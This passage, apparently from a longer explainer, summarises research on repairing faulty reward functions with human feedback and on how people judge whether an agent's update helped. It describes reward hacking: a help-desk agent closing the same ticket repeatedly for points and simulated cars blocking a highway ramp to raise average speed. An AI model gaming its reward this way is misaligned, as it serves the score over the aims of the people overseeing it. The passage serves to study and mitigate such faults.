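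The tested version of the method also assumes that the author can work out which behaviour her points make optimal. The experiment by Booth and colleagues gives good reason to doubt this. Under this assumption, a program would infer that the expert whose rewards made drinking forever the best policy wanted the agent to stay at the water. An extension of the method allows for authors who reason imperfectly, but the program would still need information about what kind of mistakes this author makes.

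### Repairing a reward after seeing the result

A program needs to assume less about the author if she can see what her reward function actually produces. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the reward function she wrote and add a correction to it:

corrected reward = written reward + g.

The program trains an agent on the written reward and shows the author pairs of examples, one from this agent and one from a reference policy, such as a policy that imitates how people already do the job. The author picks the better example in each pair. The program adjusts g to fit these choices, trains the agent again and repeats the process.

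At the help desk, one example might show the agent closing the same ticket again and again, and the other might show an employee solving the problem. The author prefers the employee's example, although the agent earned more points. Her preference doesn't show which fix to make, since the program could either raise the points for solving problems or lower the points for closing tickets repeatedly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' program is designed to favour lowering points, because most known cases of agents exploiting a reward involve one that gives too many points for something. It is also designed to avoid changing the points where they already agree with her judgement.

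They tested the repair on four simulated tasks whose rewards had known faults, most of them easy mistakes to make. A reward for pandemic policy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept strict lockdowns when few people were ill. A reward for average speed on a highway led self-driving cars to block a ramp so that other vehicles could not join. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the repaired rewards produced agents that did as well as or better than those from every other method, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. In the highway task, the advantage over all the other methods was never statistically significant. With further training on the repaired insulin reward, the agent eventually began to do worse, so a repair that works at first may stop working as training continues.

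Examining the reward function could not have established the omission in the lockdown case. Comparisons revealed the omission because it changed what the agent did. An omission that affects only rare situations would stay hidden until one of those situations appeared among the examples. The author also has to watch the agent misbehave, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so with real customers. The "author" here was again a formula that used the true reward, although its answers included some random errors.

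Someone who corrects an agent has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how people make this decision. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a small grid while avoiding lava, and pointed out the moves they would have made differently. The system then picked the agent that best matched their corrections from several ready-made ones. The researchers told participants that this new agent could be worse than the old one. After five rounds, participants chose whether the agent or they themselves should play for a bonus.

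One group was told only that the agent had changed. Each of the other groups saw the old and new agents side by side on one kind of grid: the one they had just corrected, a random one, or the one where the two agents' scores differed most. People who saw the grid with the largest difference in scores were significantly better at telling whether the change had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. They were also less likely to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

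Participants learned in advance what each ball was worth, so the study tested whether they could judge an agent against a given aim, not whether they could work out their own aims. The system used the same values to find the grid with the greatest contrast. It would not have a real operator's values, because those are what it is meant to learn. It could instead look for situations in which the old and new agents act differently, which requires no knowledge of what the operator wants, but Solomon and colleagues did not test that version. If the shop owner added a limit and typed 3 days when she meant 30, such a system could show her a customer on day 10 whom the old agent would have paid and the new one would turn away.
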